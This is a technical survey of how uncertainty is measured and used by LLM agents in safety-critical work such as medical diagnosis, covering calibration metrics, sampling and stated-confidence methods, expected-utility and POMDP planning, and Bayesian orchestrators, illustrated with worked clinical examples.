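# Uncertainty quantification for AI agents in safety-critical decisions

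## What an acting AI system can be uncertain about, and how uncertainty is measured

Uncertainty quantification is the practice of estimating how likely a system's output is to be wrong, or which outcomes remain plausible. For example, a weather forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain, and anyone can check such forecasts by counting how often rain follows them. In artificial intelligence, the practice now centres on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Until about 2024, researchers mostly studied these models' uncertainty in single answers to single questions, using some method to assign a number to each answer.

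An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Research on the uncertainty of agents is recent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gathered a core set of 120 papers and found almost no work on agents from before 2024. The number of papers on agents then rose sharply through 2025 and was still growing in 2026. Most of the field's tools come from question answering and fit agents imperfectly.

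### The agent loop

Medical diagnosis is a good example of this loop. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn, it can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis, which it can do only once. Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases a finding only when the agent requests it. The benchmark also tracks the total cost, charging a fixed 300 dollars for each visit and a listed price for each test.

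In its most accurate configuration, Microsoft's system named the right disease in 85.5% of these cases, compared with 20% for a group of British and American physicians. The work has since appeared in *Science*, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports the published result as more than twice the accuracy of general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. An agent with 85% accuracy still gets about 15 diagnoses in 100 wrong, and users can't tell from the overall score which ones.

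Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the loop as three moves that repeat at every turn $i$:

$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad O_i \sim P(\cdot \mid A_i, E_i), \qquad E_i = h(E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, A_i)$$

The language model $\pi$, with its set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, produces an action $A_i$ that depends on the current state and the latest observation. The patient, the laboratory or the database then returns an observation $O_i$, and a fixed rule $h$ updates the state $E_i$. The state has two parts: a log of everything that has happened, which the agent can read in full, and the contents of outside systems such as the hospital's database, which the agent sees only through the tools it calls. A step is one action and the observation that follows it, and a trajectory is the whole sequence from the request to the end.

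An agent with somewhat wider powers might question a patient, read her records, order tests and propose treatment. If she has had a fever for three weeks and has a heart murmur, two possible explanations are endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves, and lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. If a chatbot answers "lymphoma" and the truth is endocarditis, a doctor can reject the answer without harm to the patient. But an agent that can start treatment itself might give antibiotics before a nurse has drawn blood for culture. The drug may suppress the bacteria enough for later cultures to come back negative, so the mistake would affect the patient and also remove the evidence that would have revealed it.

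Some wrong actions are harmless, so two actions can have the same chance of error but very different stakes. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which takes a moment to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person.

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service named Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are sent and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. It completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January through September. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March because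 renewed medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs. When the system works alone, safety depends on whether its rules identify the requests it would get wrong, which is a problem of uncertainty quantification.

### Five sources of uncertainty

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, and further training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks, so more data or consulting the right reference can reduce it. For language models, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a prompt that has several equally valid replies, and epistemic uncertainty with a question about events after the model's training.

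The split has an exact form. Entropy, written $H$, measures how spread out a probability distribution is: it is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model, and suppose that several settings of $\theta$ are credible given the training data. Then for an outcome $y$ and a case $x$

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

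The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty within each model. The second term, called mutual information, is the epistemic part and measures how much the models disagree.

If two equally credible models each give the patient with the fever a 50% probability of endocarditis and a 50% probability of lymphoma, the total uncertainty is one bit. All of it is aleatoric, because the findings leave the diagnosis equally open under both models. If one model gives endocarditis 100% and the other gives lymphoma 100%, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. A hospital normally runs only one model, so the epistemic term is zero by construction and researchers use substitutes for it. They also dispute how far the distinction applies to agents. Lin and colleagues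 keep both types and add three sources of uncertainty that arise from acting.

**Ambiguity in the request.** Suppose a doctor types, "Work up the fever and start treatment if needed." The instruction doesn't specify whether "treatment" includes antibiotics before the culture results are back. This uncertainty is aleatoric because more medical knowledge wouldn't resolve it, although asking the doctor would.

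The system may **lack knowledge**, for example because the cultures grow a rare bacterium or because the treatment guideline changed after the model's training ended. Asking the doctor may help little in such cases, and the sensible responses are to look the matter up or hand the case over.

**Unreliable tools and environment.** The patient's record omits a penicillin allergy that a different hospital noted in its own system. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief et al., 2025) lists such defects in clinical data: missing values, documentation habits that differ between institutions, and X-rays with poor contrast. It also describes moving a model to a different hospital, which is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tuned on and those it is used on. This uncertainty is not in the model's parameters,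 so a method that examines only the model will miss it. The agent can sometimes reduce it by acting, for instance by repeating a doubtful test, which blurs the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

An agent's own language model may not reliably estimate how surprising a user's or a tool's message is. Oh and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a separate language model plays the customer. The probabilities that the agent's model gave to the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that had written them.

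**Errors carried forward.** Early on, the agent reads "murmur since childhood" in the notes and assigns it to the wrong patient. It then ranks endocarditis lower, orders scans for lymphoma, and interprets each ambiguous shadow with lymphoma in mind. Nori and colleagues name anchoring on early hypotheses among the weaknesses that one-shot medical quizzes conceal. Longer trajectories also have more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and no failure can be repaired, a trajectory of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, one of 50 steps 61%, and one of 100 steps 37%. Real agents can retry a failed step, and their steps depend on one another, so these figures are illustrative and don't predict how often a particular system will succeed.

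**Errors passed between agents.** Developers often set several agents to work on one problem, or have one model play several parts. In Nori and colleagues' system, a single language model acts as a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps the ranked list of diagnoses while another argues against the leading one. Agreement in such a group can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the odds that an illness is an infection start even, and five advisers, each right 70% of the time, all answer yes. If they err independently, each answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, bringing them to about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all five would make the same mistake on the same case, four of the answers add nothing and the probability is only 70%. Lin and colleagues call this false consensus. It can arise because the agents share training data, or because the rest followed one confident early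 message.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its source, uncertainty usually reaches the user as a number between 0 and 1, the confidence $c$ that an answer or action is right. Write $Y = 1$ for a success and $Y = 0$ for a failure. The confidence is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ it takes, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. An evaluator sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is perfect.

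Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the confidence score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case the agent got right has higher confidence than a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

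The Brier score, introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, depends on both properties. It is the average of $(c - Y)^2$, and lower is better.

Ten cases are far too few for a real evaluation, but they are enough to show how the measures can give different results. Suppose the diagnostic agent sees ten patients and diagnoses seven correctly, and consider three ways of assigning confidence to its diagnoses. The first assigns 70% to every diagnosis. The second assigns 100% to five diagnoses, all correct, and 40% to the other five, two of which are correct. The third keeps the same two groups but assigns them 95% and 85%.

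| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 95% for five, 85% for five | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The constant forecast of 70% is perfectly calibrated because the agent succeeds seven times in ten, but it doesn't help find the three failures. If a doctor has time to recheck five of the ten patients, with the constant forecast she has to choose them at random, and on average she catches 1.5 of the three errors. With the 100% and 40% scores, she can recheck the patients scored 40% and catch all three.

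The 95% and 85% scores serve that purpose equally well, since they put the patients in the same order. But they would mislead anyone who read 85% as the agent's chance of being right, because the agent got only 40% of that group right. Their Brier score is also slightly worse than the constant's. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the evaluator groups the patients. If the evaluator combines the 95% and 85% patients into one group, the average confidence is 90% and the success rate is 70%, so the ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.20 although no forecast has changed.

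All three measures require knowing which predictions were right. This is feasible for a final diagnosis but often not for a single step, because whether a scan ordered at turn four was a good idea may depend on what happens at turn nine. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 benchmarks for agents and multi-turn conversation and found that only 4 grade every turn.

### Token probabilities

Researchers have three main ways to get an uncertainty estimate from a language model, and each has had mixed results on agents so far. The one that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model already calculates. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer is the probability of that exact wording. If the model writes "infective endocarditis"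 as two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the answer's probability is 0.54.

The probability a model assigns to an answer's text depends on how the answer is worded. Longer answers score lower because the score multiplies more probabilities, and evaluators partly correct for this by averaging over the length. Synonyms also split the probability between them, so a model may be nearly certain of the disease while no single name for it scores high. Giving the model a fixed list of possible answers removes part of the problem. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), a study of interactive diagnosis, gives the model the patient's initial details, the findings so far and a list of 49 candidate diagnoses, then scores each name as a continuation of the prompt. A variant from 2022 shows the model its own proposed answer and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score.

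Scoring uncertainty from token probabilities adds almost no computation to a run, but most of the leading commercial models do not consistently provide those probabilities. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also train a small classifier on them, called a probe, to predict errors. Token scores are harder to interpret over a long task. A trajectory may contain thousands of tokens, many of them routine phrasing or formatting, so the average is a poor measure of uncertainty about the one decision that mattered. The probability of the words "order blood cultures" also does not account for the chance that the laboratory mislabels the sample.

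### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model that picks its tokens partly at random will give different answers to the same question. An evaluator can therefore ask the question ten times and count how many answers agree. If eight of the ten agree, the evaluator uses 80% as the model's confidence in that answer.

Counting requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Suppose that ten samples for the patient with the fever give "infective endocarditis" four times, "infection of the heart's inner lining" three times, "endocarditis, infectious" once and "lymphoma" twice. Treated as four different strings, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, they have an entropy of 1.85 bits, which suggests a model in serious doubt. Semantic entropy, which researchers introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before it measures the spread. A separate language model checks each pair of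 answers, and two answers join the same group if each implies the other. With groups $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and their shares $p(C_k)$ of the samples, the score is

$$-\sum_k p(C_k)\log_2 p(C_k)$$

Here endocarditis has a share of 0.8 and lymphoma 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. The original version weights each sample by its token probability, so it again requires access to those probabilities, while the counting version needs only the text of the samples.

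Mutual implication is a strict test for medicine. Nori and colleagues point out that "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" can lead two physicians to the same treatment. But only the second phrase implies the other, so the rule would treat them as different answers and overstate the uncertainty about treatment.

The approach does well on single questions. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five language models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. The two methods that did best overall score how similar the sampled answers are to one another. But if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times because of a firmly mistaken belief, the score still indicates confidence, however the answers are grouped.

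The first obstacle to sampling with agents is the amount of computation. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 model calls instead of 50. Sampling whole trajectories is harder still, because each one needs a separate run in the environment, and clinicians can't biopsy a patient ten times to see how the agent's plans would vary. A simulator can replace the patient, but differences between runs then reflect both the model's uncertainty and the randomness of the simulated patient. Actions are also harder to group than answers. Lin and colleagues note that two differently worded database queries may return the same result, while two identical requests may return different results if the database changed in between. Similarly, two orders for the same dose of a drug, placed five minutes apart, have the same wording but very different effects on the patient.

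### Stated confidence

The remaining method is to ask the model how confident it is. After the agent proposes endocarditis, for example, the developer's prompt asks for a probability from 0 to 100 that the diagnosis is correct, and the model writes "85". This method appeals to people who build agents on commercial systems because it works with any model that produces text, uses only a few extra tokens, and can accompany every action.

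The confidence figure a model states is text like any other output, and no theory ties it to the computation that produced the diagnosis. Such figures may be calibrated over many cases and still be a poor guide to this one. Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that models tend to state high, round figures, that the wording of the request changes the figure, and that training on human approval can make overconfidence worse. The figure can also shift toward whatever the other party's messages seem to favour. This matters when that party is another agent that will treat the figure as evidence.

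Long tasks make confidence harder to estimate. Confidence in an action includes a forecast of how the patient or the laboratory will respond, which is harder than judging a finished answer. The log also collects more noisy observations with every turn, and Oh and colleagues argue that stated confidence becomes increasingly inflated and unreliable as the log grows. By the fortieth turn, the model is rating its diagnosis from a record that it partly wrote itself, where a guess from turn two may appear as fact, without the doubt originally attached to it.

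## The view that agents should hold explicit probabilities and choose by expected utility

What an agent should do depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A 15% chance of endocarditis may justify weeks of antibiotics, but a 15% chance of a cold doesn't, because untreated endocarditis does far more damage. Supporters of the view in this section want an agent to keep separate, explicit numbers for how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, update the probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and take the action with the best average result. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the mathematics between the 1940s and the 1960s, and engineers later used it to plan the replies of early dialogue systems. Its use with language-model agents is recent, and most of the experiments below date from 2026.

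### The parts of a decision

Consider a patient who either has a treatable disease or doesn't. These two possibilities are the states. The agent can't see which one is true, so it holds a belief state, a probability for each: say 0.15 for disease and 0.85 for no disease. It also has a list of actions, such as treating her, leaving her untreated or ordering a test. Each combination of action and state has a utility, a number for how good the result is. Medical examples usually count costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed. For a belief $b$ and costs $c(a,s)$, the expected cost of action $a$ is

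$$\mathbb{E}[c(a)] = \sum_s b(s)\,c(a,s)$$

and the agent picks the action with the lowest sum.

The remaining part is a rule for changing the belief when a new observation $o$ arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of seeing $o$ in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,b(s')}$$

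With two states, Bayes' rule is easier to apply to odds than to probabilities. A test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and for 20% of those who don't. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If the probability of disease starts at 15%, a positive result raises it to about 44% and a negative result lowers it to about 2%.

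The simple argument for choosing by expected utility is that a hospital with thousands of similar patients will have the lowest total loss if it minimises the expected loss for each. A deeper argument rests on theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) and Leonard Savage (1954), who proved that anyone whose choices under uncertainty meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

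An agent with inconsistent probabilities can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose it gives 60% to endocarditis and 60% to its absence, and for each claim will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the diagnosis. Critics dispute some of the consistency conditions, and theorems of this kind don't guarantee accurate probabilities, so a consistent agent can still be wrong about every patient.

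### The treatment threshold

In 1980 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Let $H$ be the net harm of treating someone without the disease and $B$ the net benefit of treating someone with it. At a probability $p$ of disease, treatment is better than no treatment if $pB > (1-p)H$, which is the same as

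$$p > p^{*} = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Suppose an untreated disease causes 20 weeks of lost health, and treatment always works but causes 2 weeks of lost health in anyone who receives it. Treating a healthy person loses 2 weeks and treating a sick person saves 18, so the threshold for treatment is a disease probability $p$ of 2/(2 + 18), or 0.10. Comparing the two actions directly gives the same threshold, since treating loses 2 weeks and not treating loses $20p$ weeks on average.

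The threshold is far below 50%, so treatment can be the right choice even when the patient probably doesn't have the disease. An agent that acted only on its most likely diagnosis would not treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease, and the expected loss would be 6, compared with 2 for treatment.

A designer can describe the same trade-off to an agent in several ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) expresses one trade-off as a threshold of 33%, as a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at 2 to 1. A threshold of 10% means that a missed case is nine times as bad. Adding a third action, such as referring the patient at a fixed penalty, gives the rule for abstaining that C. K. Chow derived in 1970.

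### What a test is worth

Now suppose that the test above costs 0.3. Its value of information is the expected cost of the best action without the result, minus the expected cost of acting on the result:

$$\text{VoI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a)\mid o]\Big]$$

If the probability of disease is 15%, the best action without a test is to treat, which costs 2. With the test, 30.5% of patients get a positive result. Their probability of disease is then 44%, so the agent treats them at a cost of 2. The other 69.5% get a negative result. Their probability of disease is about 2.2%, so the agent leaves them untreated at an expected cost of about 0.43 each. The average cost is 0.305 × 2 + 0.695 × 0.43, or about 0.91, which is 1.09 less than treating everyone without a test. This saving exceeds the test's own cost of 0.3, which brings the total expected cost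 of testing first to 1.21.

| Probability of disease | Leave untreated | Treat at once | Test, then treat only if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 2.00 | 2.74 |

Suppose next that the true probability is still 0.15 but the agent wrongly believes it is 0.60. By its own calculation, a positive result would raise the probability to 87% and a negative one would lower it to 16%. Both are above 10%, so the agent would treat after either result. It therefore sees no value in the test and treats at once. Out of 100 such patients, it gives the drug to 85 who don't have the disease. Testing first would have cut that number to 17 but missed one or two of the 15 who do. The agent's error lowers expected utility by 0.79 per patient. The error also goes unnoticed, because the agent never orders the test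 that might have corrected it.

With these numbers, testing is best between probabilities of about 4% and 38%. Pauker and Kassirer's paper described the same pattern, with neither testing nor treatment below a lower limit, testing between the limits, and treatment without testing above the upper one.

Smaller errors may therefore do no harm. An agent that believed 0.30 would order the same test and respond to either result in the same way as one that knew the truth. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, prove more generally that, for the final decision in a task, acting on a wrong estimate does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. Their example is a failed software test, which may reveal a real fault or may be a fluke. At their prices, it's best to dismiss the failure if the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, to undo the change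 if it is above 0.75, and to ask a person in between. An agent that mistakes 0.5 for 0.3 still asks a person, but one that mistakes 0.7 for 0.8 undoes the change when it should have asked. Expected calibration error gives every gap the same weight, so it can penalise an agent heavily for errors that alter no decision and lightly for one that does.

Value of information also differs from the amount of information. A test can greatly reduce the agent's uncertainty without changing the treatment, so choosing questions by information gain is a separate proposal. Lin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to oversight. Their "intervention advantage" compares stepping in now with letting the agent continue.

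### Planning several steps ahead

An agent usually faces a series of choices, and its actions can change the patient as well as reveal facts about her. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The belief update then has two stages, first allowing for the change and then for the new observation:

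$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s',a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The lowest expected total cost from a belief $b$ onwards, written $V(b)$, satisfies Richard Bellman's equation:

$$V(b) = \min_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s)\,c(a,s) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b') \Big\}$$

In words, the total expected cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of acting as well as possible afterwards. "Markov" means that the current belief contains everything in the history that matters for future choices. The agent loop of the previous section has a similar structure, since the agent sees the hospital's database only through its tools. Oh and colleagues compare estimating an agent's uncertainty to belief tracking in a POMDP.

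Planning more than one test ahead can change whether an agent should retest. Suppose that the laboratory can repeat the test and that repeats err independently. After one positive result, the probability is 44%, which is above the 38% limit, so a single extra test would reduce expected loss by less than the 0.3 it adds. But a negative second result would lower the probability to 9%, where a third test is well worthwhile. With that option included, retesting has an expected loss of about 1.81, compared with 2 for treating at once. Starting from 15%, the full plan has an expected loss of about 1.15 instead of 1.21. An agent that looks only one step ahead never finds this plan. The plan depends on independent errors. If a harmless antibody caused the first false positive, it would also cause the second, and the repeats would be worthless.

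Exact planning quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible tests and five steps, there are 30,240 possible test sequences, each with 32 possible patterns of results. Working systems use approximations or keep the set of states small.

### Bayes in the layer that coordinates models and tools

A designer who applies this view to an agent has to decide where to keep the probabilities. In *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping them in the orchestrator, the program that decides which model or tool to call next. The language models can stay as they are. The orchestrator keeps probabilities for a few facts that matter for the decision, such as which of three faults caused an outage, and treats each model's message as a noisy observation. Another call is justified only if its value of information exceeds its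 cost.

If agent $i$ sends message $z$, the belief in hypothesis $h$ changes according to

$$r_t(h) \propto r_{t-1}(h)\; p_i(z \mid h)^{\alpha_i}$$

Here $p_i(z \mid h)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would send message $z$ if $h$ were true. Designers estimate it from past tasks with known outcomes, so it serves the same purpose as sensitivity and specificity. The exponent $\alpha_i$ is a reliability weight, and a value below 1 weakens the evidence.

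The weight matters when several agents share blind spots. With $\alpha = 1$, the answers of the five agreeing advisers from the previous section count as independent, and the combined probability is nearly 99%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, all five count as one answer and the probability is 70%, while $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 89%. The formula doesn't determine $\alpha$. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues suggest tuning the weights on held-out tasks or updating them as outcomes come in.

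They describe their examples as design patterns, not a finished system. They concede that prompts and fixed workflows do well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that the lack of explicit probabilities holds back agents built this way. They argue for explicit probabilities in long, high-stakes tasks with many tools, where a designer can't write a sensible rule for every combination of evidence and cost.

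### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want explicit probabilities for a different reason. They fear that very capable agents will pursue the wrong goals, so they propose a "Scientist AI" that pursues no goals. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and a second part that answers questions by estimating the probability of each answer. One intended use is to guard against harmful actions by other AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit set by people.

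The approach is Bayesian in that it averages over theories instead of trusting the best one. In standard notation, with data $D$ and a proposed action $a$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid D)$$

where $\tau$ runs over the theories. Suppose an agent wants to give penicillin to a patient whose allergy is missing from the record. A theory with 90% of the weight is that she tolerates the drug, with a 0.1% risk of a severe reaction. The other 10% goes to a theory that she is allergic, with a 30% risk. The averaged risk is about 3.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the dose, whereas one that consulted only the most probable theory would let it through.

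Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues regard a full Bayesian treatment inside a language model as out of reach in realistic systems, so their proposal does not rely on one. Scientist AI, by contrast, would need training that brings a network close to the correct averages. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is feasible because their training objective has a single best solution, which the network should approach more closely with more computing power. Their paper is a research plan and contains no measurements to test this claim.

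### Systems built since

Software is convenient for testing the orchestrator proposal because test suites show whether an answer was right. In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built a POMDP controller around six language models and ran it on nine programming benchmarks. The hidden state is whether the current program is correct. The controller can consult lightweight critics (a syntax check, a few public tests, or a second language model), ask for a revision, run the full, resource-intensive tests, or stop. They used held-out examples to estimate each critic's reliability and the chance that a revision would fix or break a program.

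In one setting, a correct program adds 100 to utility and running the full tests subtracts 90. Running them is therefore worthwhile only when the agent's probability that the program is correct exceeds 0.9, a cutoff equivalent to a treatment threshold. On a benchmark of real repository bugs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the patches, the Bayesian controllers clearly beat both a policy of always running the tests and the popular methods in which a model repeatedly criticises its own work. Planning several steps ahead helped only where revisions were likely enough to repair a program.

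The best policy depended on the cost of the full tests. When that cost was low, always running them was best. In the middle range, a simple rule of proceeding if the public tests passed did as well as the Bayesian controllers or slightly better. The Bayesian controllers had their clearest advantage when the full tests cost about as much as a correct program was worth, or more. At that cost, hardly any belief can justify running them, so part of the advantage must come from stopping early while other policies keep incurring costs.

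The belief was also a useful confidence score. On two sets of programming problems, it averaged 0.87 on a measure of how well a score identifies wrong answers, where 1 is perfect. Token probabilities and the share of successful tool calls each averaged about 0.80, though the share of successful tool calls did slightly better than the belief on the easier set.

Vatsa and Eiers went further and took most choices away from the language model. Their controller reduces a customer-service conversation to a few facts, such as which checks remain. It then looks up the best move in a table that the designers computed in advance, and calls the model only when the table has no answer. On 114 simulated telephone-support tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 alone and 109 with the controller. The controller also reduced model calls per conversation from about 21 to 1.5.

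That large improvement came from the controller making the model finish its checks, not from explicit beliefs about the hidden faults. The model alone tended to hand the customer to a human while checks remained. On another set of 114 tasks, a fixed order of checks solved 102, a random order 97, and full planning over beliefs only 93. Beliefs were more useful in ordering stock under uncertain demand, where planning over them raised the benchmark score from 0.611 to 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. In separating real software faults from chance test failures, the controller did no better than rerunning a failed test once and then asking a person.

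*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that an unmodified agent can query for an explicit belief about its surroundings and use to simulate actions before taking them. This improved the agent's success and efficiency in simulated household and science tasks. *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (2026) describes a controller that tracks whether a model's responses are reliable. None of these experiments involved patients.

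### A deployed model has no usable posterior

A Bayesian represents uncertainty about the world as a posterior, a probability distribution over the hypotheses still credible given the evidence. For a neural network, that would mean a distribution over billions of parameters. But a hospital runs the network with a single saved set of parameters, so it has no such distribution to consult.

Approximating the posterior over a network's parameters takes a lot of computation and may not help. A review by Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues cites experiments in which sampling parameters from the posterior gave worse predictions than a single trained network. Another common substitute is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but they disagree less as models grow, even though large models still make mistakes. As evidence accumulates, language models also break rules that any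 Bayesian forecaster would obey.

Supporters reply that the decision doesn't need a posterior over model parameters. A doctor can use a blood test without knowing how the analyser works, provided she knows how often it errs. Similarly, an orchestrator needs to know how often a model names endocarditis in patients who have it and in patients who don't. The experiments on coding agents support this reply, since the controllers worked with ordinary models and their measured error rates.

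But the error rates then become the hard part to estimate. Programmers can label thousands of past cases by running tests. In medicine, the true diagnosis may become known months later or never, and mainly for patients whom someone chose to investigate. Rates from one hospital may also be wrong for another. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own proposal and recommend weakening the updates, recalibrating often, and abstaining when the belief is fragile.

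Bayes' rule also can't find a possibility that is missing from the list, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. All the probability goes to the listed possibilities. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* used 49 candidate diagnoses. If a patient had a fiftieth disease, a controller with that list could become very confident in the listed disease that best fit the findings. A designer can add an "other" category, but then has to estimate how probable each finding would be under unlisted diseases.

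### The probabilities may be incoherent

A model's stated probability is a poor input to any calculation if the model writes "30%" but acts as if the risk were 5%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this mismatch on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked four language models for the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

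The test checks whether a model's decision helps predict who is ill once its stated probability is known. The decision would not help if that probability contained everything the model had gathered about the patient. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and task, though only modestly for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations.

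The models did worse on a different check. Before a test, the present probability must equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result. In the worked example, 0.305 × 0.443 + 0.695 × 0.022 is 0.15. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked the models for each of these quantities separately, using patient characteristics in place of test results. The models' answers typically missed this equality by a much wider margin than those of a simple statistical model trained on the data. This matters because calculating the value of information depends on these forecasts.

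Small models are much less coherent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models cases from 20 datasets, with the costs of a false alarm and a missed case. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Mentioning the costs also changed the probabilities they gave, although the evidence was the same. When the researchers left out a cost needed for the decision, the models identified what was missing in only 11% to 43% of cases.

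Fine-tuning fixed much of this. After training, the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the description was of a familiar kind, though all the models did worse on unfamiliar descriptions. The training target was each model's own earlier probability, so the method teaches consistency but not accuracy. The agent that believes the probability is 0.60 when it is actually 0.15 already treats, as its belief and the costs require, so no test of coherence would detect its error.

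A second reply is to have the model estimate the probabilities and let ordinary software choose the actions. Vatsa and Eiers tried this in a simulated coding job where they knew the true probabilities. A task took 32 to 33 minutes of simulated work when the model chose each move itself, and 29.9 minutes when a standard solver chose using the model's estimates, the same as with the true probabilities. This is direct evidence for the view, since rough estimates were good enough once software did the calculations. However, it comes from one artificial task with few states, and software can't correct an estimate that falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

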